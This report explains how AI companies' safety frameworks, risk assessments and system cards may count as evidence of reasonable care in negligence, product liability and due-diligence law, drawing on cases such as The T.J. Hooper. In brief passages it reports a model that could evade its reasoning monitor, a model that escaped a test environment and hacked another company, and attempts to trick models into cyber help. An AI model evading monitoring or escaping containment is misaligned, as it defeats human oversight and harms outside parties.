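# AI companies' safety frameworks and pre-release risk assessments as legal due diligence

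## What do AI companies promise before a release, and what does the law mean by due diligence?

A safety framework is a frontier developer's published policy for finding severe risks in its models and responding to them. Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework. Before a major release, the developer tests the new model and writes a pre-release risk assessment, its judgement of the model's risks. When it releases the model, it also publishes a system card, which reports the tests, risks and safeguards.

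In 2023, AI companies voluntarily began to adopt safety frameworks and assess risks before a release. Legislatures have since written parts of this practice into law, and people who say that AI products harmed them have begun to sue. A company that can show a court extensive records of its tests and safeguards will look careful, but whether those records count in its favor legally depends on what they contain and on the kind of claim it faces.

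### From framework to system card

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is a good example because OpenAI has since taken a model through every stage of it, up to the highest risk level. The second version, from April 2025, covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research itself). OpenAI chose these because it thinks each could plausibly lead to "severe harm", which it defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. The harm must also be new compared with what people could do with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or irreparable.

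That definition limits the framework's use in court. A lawsuit alleging that a chatbot encouraged one user to harm himself concerns a risk far below the definition's threshold. OpenAI handles persuasion, for instance, under other policies.

OpenAI sets two capability thresholds for each kind of ability, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger further safeguards. A model at the High threshold significantly widens an existing route to severe harm, while one at the Critical threshold opens a route with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model is at High if it can, for example, automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It is at Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards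 before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

Testing starts with automated evaluations, for which OpenAI sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model has crossed a threshold. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, with the best tools available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI treats the result as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities, since people may later find better ways to draw them out. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders. The panel can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper study, such as work by outside experts. It makes what the framework calls a holistic judgement based on all the evidence,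 so no single score is decisive.

If the model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI prepares a Safeguards Report. The report lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguard against each, the evidence that each safeguard works, and the risk that remains. The panel then recommends release, more testing or different conditions. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and may reject the recommendation, while a board committee oversees the process. After a major release, OpenAI publishes the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons, redacting what it thinks necessary.

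Two clauses limit what OpenAI's framework promises. OpenAI promises outside testing only if it decides that a release warrants it, and then only "when available and feasible". It also reserves the right to adjust its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker protection, but it must then announce the change, conclude that the change does not meaningfully raise overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer.

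### The sequence on a real model

OpenAI went through these steps in the summer of 2026 with its model GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August it concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Later tests strengthened the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it assembled a second test from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Human experts then had it target a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it built working attacks on both.

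On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the threshold had been met. It had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, which it now judged sufficient. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for the previous model. OpenAI released Astra two days later.

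OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the summary of findings released with Astra, contains evidence that either side could use in a hypothetical lawsuit. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. But OpenAI also found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning, which the company monitors for signs of trouble, and that the model could sometimes evade this monitoring under adversarial testing. OpenAI knew about this weakness and disclosed it when it released the model.

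The case also shows how much of the process one company controls. OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests and judged the safeguards. The April 2025 framework contains no standard for Critical safeguards and instead requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified one. The framework also calls for an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, meaning a level at which it works well enough, but the September post gives the 91.5% without any such level and leaves further detail to the system card. A company in this position chooses the thresholds, tests and safeguards by which others will judge its conduct, which this report calls bar-setting. The bar need not be low, and OpenAI did hold Astra back for weeks, but a company that followed its own framework has not necessarily been careful.

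### How other promises differ, and where they came from

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, takes a different approach in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026), which it describes as a "voluntary framework". The policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings (systems that might pursue aims their developer did not intend), and for automated research. For each threshold, one column lists what Anthropic plans to do itself, and another lists what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it declines to promise to do alone. Anthropic describes the targets in a companion roadmap as public goals, not hard commitments. A lawyer looking for an enforceable promise would have to read the policy closely, because it mixes plans, goals, recommendations and commitments.

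In addition to the system card that comes with a model, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers its models together. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and decide whether the assessment is adequate. The board and a separate trust must also approve it if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks anyway.

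Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a long argument. Its section on misaligned models makes numbered claims, each with its own degree of confidence. Expected harm from known misalignment "is low", while catastrophic harm from one kind of unknown misalignment is only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The report also includes a section on limitations. It is much more candid than most corporate safety paperwork, and a plaintiff's lawyer could quote it as easily as the company's lawyer could.

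Reaching a threshold does not always trigger a fixed response. Anthropic promises to delay development in certain situations that depend on where its competitors stand, and says it would strongly consider a pause in others. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

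In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House that they would have their systems tested before release, partly by outsiders. Anthropic published the first version of its safety policy that September, and OpenAI followed with its first Preparedness Framework in December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. None of these promises gave a regulator the power to enforce it or set a penalty for breaking it.

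Anthropic's first policy contained a similar pledge to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready, but the company dropped the pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. By then the frameworks had become a model for legislators. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes them as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

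The companies responded to those laws with a second set of documents, so a claim that a company "broke its framework" needs to specify which one. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53 and other legal requirements. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate, as a voluntary statement of best practice. The compliance framework covers cyber attacks, which are missing from the voluntary policy's thresholds. OpenAI (2026) made a similar split in May with its Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, while its Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its internal decisions.

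### What a negligence claim has to prove

An injured person who sues over a careless release will usually claim negligence, the branch of law that makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take proper care. In the United States, negligence law is mostly made by judges and varies by state, but the basic outline is the same in every state. The plaintiff must establish a duty, a breach of that duty, causation and damage, and show that each is more likely than not.

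van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, offer a scenario that helps to fix the ideas. A company releases a powerful model without carefully checking how people might misuse it. Within months a criminal uses it to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars' worth of damage, and could not have done so without the model.

*Duty* means that the company owed care to the person harmed. Everyone owes a general duty not to expose others to unreasonable risk of injury or property damage, so the parties seldom dispute this element. The worm case is harder than most because a third party deliberately caused the harm. Courts have split over whether gun makers are liable for shootings, which is a comparable question. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect that many courts would allow such a suit against an AI developer if the misuse was foreseeable,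 and they note that developers' own public warnings help show that it was.

*Breach* means that the company failed to take reasonable care, which is the care a reasonably careful actor would have taken in its place. The frameworks and system cards are mainly relevant here. The standard is objective. Choi (2024) explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that a developer is not excused because it didn't know about a commonly used technique, but it isn't expected to have adopted research that is not yet established in practice. Because the standard is about how people should behave, a whole industry can fall below it.

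*Causation* requires that the harm would not have happened without the company's conduct and that the link between them is not too remote. A developer might admit that it skipped a test and still win by showing that the test would not have changed the outcome. It might also argue that nobody could have foreseen the chain of events. Choi finds this argument weak when the developer claims that the model's unpredictability broke the causal chain, because the plaintiff's complaint is that the company released a volatile system without proper controls.

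*Damage* means an actual injury, normally to a person's body or property. Courts often reject claims for purely financial loss. Conduct that causes no damage can't support a negligence claim, however reckless it was. If a company promises to run a test and doesn't, but no damage results, it isn't liable in negligence for breaking the promise, though it might be liable under other laws.

A judge decides whether a duty exists, and a jury ordinarily decides what reasonable care required. The jurors decide this after the harm, for one set of facts, with the help of expert witnesses who will often disagree. In most of continental Europe, professional judges decide it instead. Neither system leaves the decision to the company, its Safety Advisory Group or the industry.

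Choi sees some merit in applying to AI the rule that courts use for doctors, under which a professional is liable only for departing from an established custom of the field, because AI practice is changing quickly and experts disagree about method. That rule would make published frameworks far more useful to a defendant. But it is a proposal, and the default standard for a business is reasonable care.

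Some claims fall under strict liability, which makes a defendant pay for the harm it caused even if it took every precaution. American courts apply that rule to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and are slow to add new ones. Parts of product liability law are also strict, to a degree that differs between states. A perfect testing record is no defense to a truly strict claim, though testing can prevent the accident that would lead to one.

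### Due diligence as a duty, a defence and a synonym

Companies and commentators often describe pre-release testing as due diligence. Lawyers use that phrase for several things with quite different consequences.

Due diligence can mean a process that a statute requires a company to carry out. France's 2017 duty-of-vigilance law, for example, requires large companies to draw up, publish and put into effect a plan to identify and prevent serious harm to human rights, health and the environment, in their own operations and in those of their subsidiaries and regular suppliers. A company without an adequate plan is in breach even if no one has been hurt, and a court can order it to comply. SB 53 resembles this model, although it does not use the term "due diligence".

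Due diligence can also mean a defence, a set of facts that defeats a claim if the defendant proves them. The best-known American version comes from section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. When a company sells shares to the public and its registration statement contains a materially false statement, investors can sue the directors and the underwriting banks without proving that they were careless. Those defendants avoid liability if they prove that they investigated reasonably and reasonably believed the statement to be true. The company itself cannot use this defence, on the view that it should answer for its own statements.

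On 10 November 2026 Anthropic filed an amended prospectus stating that it had met its threshold for AI-driven acceleration of research, based on what it expects from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this with the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, in which Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner observes that both can be true, since one statement concerns a single model and the other the company's overall direction. But the prospectus now includes a judgement made under a safety framework, and section 11 will apply to the prospectus once the registration takes effect. If such a statement proved materially false, the directors and banks might need the due-diligence defence, and their evidence would include the risk assessments.

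Canada has a broader version for regulatory offences. In *R v Sault Ste Marie* (1978), Ontario had prosecuted a city over water pollution from a waste site that a contractor ran for it. The Supreme Court of Canada held that for offences of this type the prosecution need only prove the forbidden act. The accused is acquitted if it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it took all reasonable care. Canadian lawyers call these "strict liability" offences, a confusing term because strict liability in a civil suit usually means that care is no excuse. The defence applies only to prosecutions and does not by itself defeat a neighbour's claim for compensation.

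Most often, though, "due diligence" just means reasonable care. An executive who says the company did its due diligence on a model means that the company looked into the risks properly.

Ordinary American negligence law has no due-diligence defence as such, partly because the burden of proof is different. Under section 11 and in *Sault Ste Marie*, the defendant must prove its care, and wins if it does. In negligence, the plaintiff must prove the lack of care, and the defendant's testing records are evidence in reply, which a jury may believe, discount or hold against the company. There is no list of steps a company can complete to end the case.

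Choi expects compliance with government-backed AI standards to be persuasive evidence of reasonable care, but not automatic proof of it. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe the usual rule similarly, saying that meeting regulatory requirements is necessary to avoid liability but not sufficient, unless a legislature has decided otherwise. Compliance with a framework that a company wrote for itself can hardly carry more legal weight than compliance with a regulation.

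The dispute therefore depends on what the documents prove. A jury may accept them as evidence that the company took reasonable care, in which case the claim fails. If the company loses on that point, the documents may still reduce what it pays, mainly by weakening the case for punitive damages, which courts generally reserve for conduct much worse than a lapse. They may also increase the company's exposure. A risk assessment can prove that the company knew of a danger, and a framework gives the plaintiff a list of steps to compare with what the company did. For some harms, the documents may have no legal effect because the framework never dealt with the risk, and they would then benefit only the company's reputation. Court judgments will reveal these effects slowly and in part. As van der Merwe and colleagues note, the vast majority of viable claims settle before judgment, and in a settlement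 the parties decide privately how much the documents affect the amount.

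## Does following a published framework show reasonable care?

In an American negligence case, a frontier developer may show the jury that it followed its own safety framework and tested its model as thoroughly as its competitors did. The jury may find this persuasive, or it may decide that the whole industry tests too little and find the company negligent anyway. The best-known case for this rule is The T.J. Hooper (1932), a dispute over two tugboats.

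### The tugs without working radios

In March 1928 two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, left Virginia for New York and New England, each towing three barges of coal. Around midnight on 8 March, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where ships could shelter from storms. A gale caught them off New Jersey the next day, and the last barge in each tow sank.

The US Weather Bureau broadcast forecasts by radio twice a day. Four other tugs had left Virginia with similar tows on the same afternoon as the *Hooper* and the *Montrose*, and all four took shelter at the breakwater on 8 March. Three of their captains testified, and the trial judge concluded they had gone in because of the radio forecasts. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had radios too, but these belonged to the captains and did not work properly. The captain of the *Montrose* admitted he would have taken shelter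 if he had heard the forecasts.

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1931), no statute required the tugs to carry radio receivers, so the trial judge in the Southern District of New York had to decide whether a careful owner would have supplied them. The judge decided that a careful owner would have. A captain had testified that 90% of the tugs working along the coast had radios, and the judge considered this almost a universal practice. On that view, the owner had failed to follow industry custom.

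The owner appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand upheld the result but rejected the finding that tugs customarily carried radios, since only one company supplied them to its tugs and the others left the matter to their crews. Hand held the owner liable even though it had done what most owners did, because a good enough radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and it gave slow tugs with heavy tows a warning they could not get any other way.

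Hand accepted that reasonable care usually matches common practice. But he wrote that an industry "never may set its own tests, however persuasive be its usages", because courts must ultimately decide what reasonable care requires. He added that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

A less famous passage in the opinion concerns due diligence. The barge owner's contracts excused it if it had used reasonable means to make the barges seaworthy, and it argued that it had used due diligence. It had inspected the barges, but the court found that its inspections of the pumps, at least, were "perfunctory", and that adequate ones would have prevented the loss. Similarly, a company that carried out a pre-release risk assessment may still have to prove that the assessment was adequate.

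### What a jury may do with evidence of custom

Hand's rule is now standard. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, publishes Restatements, which summarize judge-made law and often influence courts but do not bind them. Under Section 13 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, quoted in Open Casebook's teaching materials, following a custom is evidence that the defendant took care but "does not preclude a finding of negligence". Departing from a custom is evidence of negligence, but a jury may reject that evidence.

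Under New Mexico's model jury instruction (published on NMOneSource), compliance with industry customs or government rules "is evidence of ordinary care, but it is not conclusive". Defendants are normally entitled to present such evidence to the jury. In *Ludman v. Davenport Assumption High School* (2017), a baseball player sued a school after being hit by a foul ball in an unprotected part of its dugout. Iowa's Supreme Court ordered a new trial, partly because the trial judge had stopped the school from presenting evidence of custom.

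The Restatement gives compliance with a statute the same limited effect. But breaking a statute is much more serious than breaking a custom. Kritchevsky (2018), in *What Does Law Have to Do With It?*, gives the example of a child who drowns in a hotel's unfenced pool. If the law required a fence, most states treat the hotel as automatically negligent (negligence per se), and the jury decides only whether the hotel broke the law and whether that caused the death. If only the hotel industry's guidelines called for a fence, the jury weighs those guidelines along with the other evidence.

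The Restatement puts the standards of private organisations and the recommendations of government agencies in the same category as custom. A developer's safety framework has at most that status unless a statute gives it more. It carries less weight than a real custom because it reflects only the defendant's judgement rather than that of many companies.

Falling below a common standard tends to hurt a company more than meeting it helps, because meeting it shows only that the company does what others do. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts generally treat a failure to follow safety-related industry standards as strong evidence of negligence. A developer that skips a test all its competitors run would therefore find the omission hard to defend.

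### Weighing the cost of a test against the risk

Hand offered a more direct way to judge care in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). A barge carrying flour broke loose in New York harbour, and a tanker's propeller tore a hole in it. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak because the attendant had gone ashore the previous evening. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for the sinking.

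Hand wrote that the answer depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of taking adequate precautions (B). An owner who leaves out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

The precaution would have cost less than the loss it guarded against multiplied by the probability of that loss. Hand concluded that the owner should have had an attendant aboard during daylight working hours and had to bear part of the loss.

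Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it. Their burden has to be compared with the reduction in expected loss, which is the fall in probability multiplied by L.

Suppose an extra round of testing would cost a developer $5 million and cut the chance of a $2 billion harm from 1% to 0.5%. The expected loss would fall from $20 million to $10 million. Because that reduction is twice the cost of the testing, leaving it out is careless, even if no framework requires it and no competitor does it.

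This conclusion depends on the numbers. If the test only cut the risk to 0.8%, it would be worth $4 million, and the company could reasonably skip it. The company could also reasonably skip the test if running it delayed the release and cost another $6 million, bringing the total burden to $11 million. The public's loss from a delay may count too. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) defends negligence over stricter rules partly because negligence can account for the benefits that models bring to people other than the developer and its customers.

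Nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe to within half a percentage point, and jurors rarely do this arithmetic. Under California's standard instruction, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted. The formula is still useful because it directs attention to a particular precaution, what it would have cost and what it would have prevented. It does not include compliance with a framework.

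Industry practice is evidence of what values to use in the Hand formula. If three competitors run a test, a company will struggle to argue that the test is unaffordable. If none of them runs it, the test may be expensive or uninformative, or they may all be omitting a precaution they should take. In *Carroll Towing*, Hand did not decide whether an attendant had to stay aboard at night, and he thought that harbour custom should perhaps control if it did not require this.

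The invented example also raises a problem with causation. A plaintiff who proves that the company should have run the test must still prove that running it would probably have prevented the harm. Here the test would have prevented half of the harms that occur without it, so the chance that it would have prevented this plaintiff's harm is 50%. "More likely than not" means more than 50%, so a plaintiff with only these statistics would lose even though the company was careless.

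Ramakrishnan discusses a similar argument by Gabriel Weil, another law professor, who favours strict liability because he thinks the opacity of AI models will make it hard to link a missing test to an injury. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement to prove such a link when it would defeat a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi ruled that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may find that the negligence caused it.

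Judges are more willing to be lenient with a plaintiff on causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. A good testing record can weaken that evidence, and so help a developer on causation as well as on breach.

### Do AI companies have a custom?

An industry practice can count as a custom without being universal. In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), which Open Casebook reprints, a tenant sued his landlord after the ordinary glass in his bathtub enclosure injured him. Shatterproof glass was becoming the standard for this use, and New York's highest court held that the jury could consider this in deciding whether the landlord had been careless. But a practice has to be definite enough that someone in the business should have known about it.

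In general terms, frontier developers have a custom of adopting a safety framework, testing their models and publishing a system card. A company that released a frontier model without doing any of these would be departing from that custom.

A lawsuit will usually concern a particular test or safeguard, though, and the companies differ on these details. OpenAI's framework has thresholds for cybersecurity, which Anthropic's voluntary policy lacks, while Anthropic's has a threshold for misaligned systems, which OpenAI's lacks. Even where two frameworks cover the same ability, the companies may set different thresholds and accept different evidence that a safeguard works. A defendant can't easily claim to have followed industry custom on a point where companies have no common practice.

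Hand faced the same problem with the radios, which some tugs had and others did not. The Second Circuit held that in such a case the owners who thought the device necessary "were right, and the others too slack". Applied literally to AI, this rule would make the strictest developer's practice the standard for all developers. A plaintiff could search the published frameworks for one that required the test the defendant had not run, and present it to the jury.

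That is probably too strong. A radio was cheap and obviously valuable, so Hand could settle the question quickly. An AI evaluation may be expensive, and experts may disagree about whether it measures anything useful. One company's decision to run it shows that it was feasible for that company, and perhaps that someone thought it worthwhile, but a defendant can fairly argue that its own method was as good. Ramakrishnan suggests a law that would revive something like Hand's reasoning for the worst cases. A developer would face extra damages or penalties if it caused a catastrophe after omitting a concrete precaution that a comparable developer used and that might well have prevented the catastrophe.

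Choi considers extending to AI a rule for doctors that would help defendants whose frameworks differ from those of other companies. Under that rule, a doctor who follows a minority school of thought has taken due care, even if most other doctors strongly disagree. AI developers could likewise each defend their own framework, except for practices that are obviously unacceptable. But malpractice law has been moving away from this much deference. UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care* notes that the American Law Institute's 2024 Restatement on medical malpractice adopts a "reasonable physician" standard, which professional custom informs but does not determine.

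The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework for organisations that build or use AI. Because the defendant did not write it, a plaintiff can't object that the company set the rules it wants the jury to apply. In that respect, the framework should carry more weight than a company's own document.

NIST's framework is very general. Choi points out that it lists principles such as safety, resilience, privacy and fairness, and leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to "human judgment". NIST also acknowledged a "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods". Almost any serious developer could argue that it follows principles this broad, but a jury would learn little from that argument about whether a given model needed another month of testing.

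A company's own framework is more specific than NIST's but less independent. OpenAI's describes what a dangerous level of cyber ability looks like and what must happen when a model reaches it. A jury can check the company's conduct against those terms, but OpenAI wrote them itself. The most persuasive evidence would be compliance with a standard from an independent body that specified which tests to run and what results were good enough. NIST's framework specifies neither, so a developer that relies on it will still need expert witnesses to explain why its tests were adequate.

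### When care is not the main question

Testing records are less useful against a strict product liability claim, which depends on whether the product was defective. Ramakrishnan describes the law as unsettled on whether an AI model is a "product" that such claims can cover. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the first major American suit over harm from a chatbot of this kind, a federal trial judge in Florida ruled that the chatbot was a product, and the parties then agreed to settle. A Missouri appeals court has held that the Lyft ride-hailing app is a product, while a California trial court has held that social media platforms are not.

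Even if AI models are products, strict liability claims can resemble negligence claims. The maker's care is irrelevant when an item has a manufacturing defect. But when the plaintiff challenges the design or the warnings, many courts weigh risks against benefits, much as they do in negligence. Under one California test, however, the plaintiff only has to prove that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, whereas in negligence the burden stays with the plaintiff.

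In a negligence case the jury judges what the company did, including how it tested the model, while in a design case it judges the finished product and whether a safer design was feasible. Ramakrishnan thinks the design test fits AI badly, because developers discover much of a model's behaviour after training and did not design it in the usual sense. If a company missed a hidden tendency because it tested too little, asking jurors about "an alternative design" is an indirect way to raise the inadequate testing. Catherine Sharkey, a law professor who favours product liability for AI, replies that a plaintiff can cite testing decisions in a product claim too. Ramakrishnan agrees, but expects that jurors would misjudge their importance.

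States differ on whether a company in a strict liability case can mention industry standards. *Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc's analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, reports that most states and the federal courts consider them, but a minority of states do not. Fryc's example is *Sullivan v. Werner Co.* (2021), a Pennsylvania case about a man who fell through the platform of a mobile scaffold. The trial judge refused to let the manufacturer tell the jury that the scaffold met industry standards. The appeals court agreed, and Pennsylvania's Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2023. The reasoning is that such standards concern the manufacturer's conduct, while strict liability concerns the product. A developer facing a similar claim in Pennsylvania might not be allowed to tell the jury that it complied with NIST's framework.

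Product liability also has gaps, because it covers only products sold or otherwise distributed commercially. It would not normally apply if a developer used a model only inside the company, or if someone stole the model because the developer had guarded it poorly. Ramakrishnan cites an incident in July 2026 in which an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked into another company. OpenAI hadn't sold that model to anyone. A claim over such an incident would have to rely on negligence, and would depend mainly on what precautions the developer took.

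### The proposed malfunction rule

Ramakrishnan proposes a change to negligence law that would make a testing record less useful there too. Normally a plaintiff must produce some evidence of carelessness, often from an expert, or the judge will end the case before it reaches a jury. Under Ramakrishnan's "behavioral malfunction" rule, proof of the model's behaviour, such as a chatbot encouraging a user to commit suicide, could be enough to reach the jury. The jury could then infer that the developer was careless, but would not have to. A more aggressive version would require the developer to prove that it had been careful.

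Courts already allow a similar inference for some accidents, under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). If a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, a jury may infer that someone in the warehouse was careless, because barrels don't usually fall out of windows otherwise. It is harder to decide which kinds of AI behaviour justify the same inference. Ramakrishnan suggests that a model malfunctions if it does something that would be a crime or a deliberate civil wrong for a human, or if it violates clear public expectations of safety. Courts could also consider whether the model acted against its developer's specific intentions.

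The case for the rule is mostly practical. Frontier developers know far more about their models than anyone who might testify against them. Former employees of those companies founded many of the leading independent testing groups, and the groups depend on the companies for access to models. So an injured person may struggle to find a qualified expert willing to testify. Ramakrishnan admits that victims of egregious behaviour could probably find enough evidence anyway. But finding it costs money, which lowers the settlements they can get and may deter some of them from suing.

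The milder version would still let a developer show the jury its framework, test results and safeguards. But the developer could no longer win early on the ground that the plaintiff has no evidence of carelessness. Most cases settle, so this would probably cost developers money even in cases that never reach a jury.

The rule would be easiest to apply to a chatbot that acts against its own user. It is less clear how it would apply when a criminal tricks a model into writing a computer worm. The developer could argue that the model did what the user asked, and the plaintiff could argue that the model was supposed to refuse. The quality of the safeguards and the evidence from testing them would then matter again.

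### Punitive damages

Compliance helps a company most when the jury considers punitive damages, because these depend on how badly the company behaved. Fryc reports that state and federal courts have generally treated compliance with industry standards as a sign of good faith. A developer that ran every test in its framework and still missed a danger has good evidence that it cared about safety, even if the jury finds the tests inadequate.

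The exceptions mostly involve companies that knew about a particular danger. In *Flax v. DaimlerChrysler* (2008), a minivan's front seat collapsed backwards in a collision and killed a baby sitting behind it. DaimlerChrysler argued that its seats met the federal standard and were similar to other manufacturers' seats, but Tennessee's Supreme Court upheld more than $13 million in punitive damages. According to Fryc, the company knew that a risk remained and neither warned people nor fixed it.

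*General Motors v. Moseley* (1994) concerned a fatal fire in a pickup truck. A Georgia appeals court held that following industry standards did not rule out punitive damages, though it ordered a new trial for other reasons. According to Fryc, the manufacturer had actively resisted safer designs for economic reasons.

Frontier developers are especially exposed to this kind of argument because they look for dangers that general standards don't mention. Once a developer has found one, it can't rely on having met the standard and has to show that it responded sensibly. OpenAI's disclosure that Astra could sometimes evade monitoring would help it against a claim that it concealed the weakness. A jury could still ask whether OpenAI should have fixed the weakness before releasing the model, and would want to know what the company did about it in the meantime.

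### Do voluntary standards already have legal force?

Fryc argues that voluntary AI standards such as NIST's framework are becoming "de facto legal requirements", and that courts are already using them to define reasonable care.

The evidence for the claim about courts is thin. Fryc cites two negligence decisions, one in a suit against a school district and the other in a suit against a cruise line. They are good evidence that judges admit voluntary standards, and they make it likely that judges will admit NIST's AI framework too. But the decisions date from 2000 and 2012, and NIST first published its framework in 2023, so they can't show that any court has used it.

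Fryc also overstates the effect of standards in strict liability, writing that following widely adopted ones can be "dispositive", or decisive, in most such cases over AI. In Pennsylvania the jury may not hear about the standards, and New Mexico has a strict liability instruction comparable to the negligence instruction that calls compliance "not conclusive". Even in a state that admits the evidence, a jury can find a product defective although it met every industry standard.

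A voluntary standard gains legal force if a legislature adopts it. Kritchevsky notes that courts have applied negligence per se to private standards that a legislature has ratified, so breaking one can be enough to establish carelessness. A few states have instead made compliance with NIST's framework a defence to certain claims. Where no such statute applies, a plaintiff's expert can criticise a developer for ignoring the framework, and even a developer that follows it may have to explain why it left out a $5 million test.

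## Can a company's own rules and risk findings be used against it?

Most American courts allow a company's own rules and risk findings to be used against it, though a broken internal rule or a worrying test result seldom decides a case alone. An injured person can argue that the developer broke its own safety rules, that it took on a protective task and did it carelessly, or that its risk assessment proves it knew about the danger. These arguments are decades older than AI, and lawyers are now using versions of them in suits over chatbots, which have so far led to few rulings.

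### Breaking a rule the company wrote

In January 1962, a Los Angeles police officer driving to a suspected bank robbery with his lights and siren on collided with Arthur Dillenbeck's car at an intersection. Witnesses testified that Dillenbeck had a green light. Dillenbeck died, and his wife and son sued the city. They wanted the jury to see police training bulletins that advised officers to slow to about 15 miles per hour when crossing a blind intersection against a signal. The officer put his speed at 30, and several witnesses put it at between 40 and 60. The trial judge excluded the bulletins, and the jury found for the city.

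California's Supreme Court reversed the judgment in *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968). Justice Tobriner explained that an employer's safety rules are evidence of what due care requires because they reflect "an informed judgment as to the feasibility of certain precautions". An employer that orders a precaution has presumably decided that its staff can take it and still do their work. In Hand's formula, the rule is the defendant's own evidence that the burden of taking the precaution was bearable.

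The city had objected that the bulletins were only advice, and two dissenting justices agreed. The majority thought the label was unimportant. It asked whether a document showed specifically how the employer had balanced public safety against getting the work done, and a guideline could do that even if it left room for discretion. In an earlier case, for example, the court had let a jury see a rule that told train drivers to slow down a "sufficient" distance before a crossing.

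By this reasoning, Anthropic probably could not keep its safety targets from a Californian jury by calling them goals. Vague wording might keep them out because, unlike a test score that triggers a named safeguard, a general promise to take safety seriously shows very little about how the company balanced safety against speed.

An employer can still argue that its own rule should carry little weight. The city was free to tell the jury that it had been too cautious when it wrote the bulletins, or that they did not suit this emergency.

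Indiana's courts are more protective of companies that set themselves high standards. Ruth Ann Wright slipped on a puddle in the outdoor garden area of a Wal-Mart in Carmel. The store's manual told staff to deal with spills immediately, although witnesses disagreed about whether it applied outdoors. The trial judge told the jurors that breaches of the manual tended to show what Wal-Mart recognised as ordinary care. The jurors assessed Wright's damages at $600,000 and reduced them by 30% for her own carelessness.

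In *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Wright* (2002), Indiana's Supreme Court ordered a new trial. It reasoned that a company may demand more of its staff than the law does, or write a rule for reasons unrelated to safety, such as making the shop look clean. The court also wanted companies to be able to follow best practices without turning them into legal duties. According to Case Clips (2010), a digest on the Indiana courts' website, an Indiana appeals court later applied this reasoning to a case where the jury instruction allowed jurors to find a school negligent merely because it had not put together a first-aid team.

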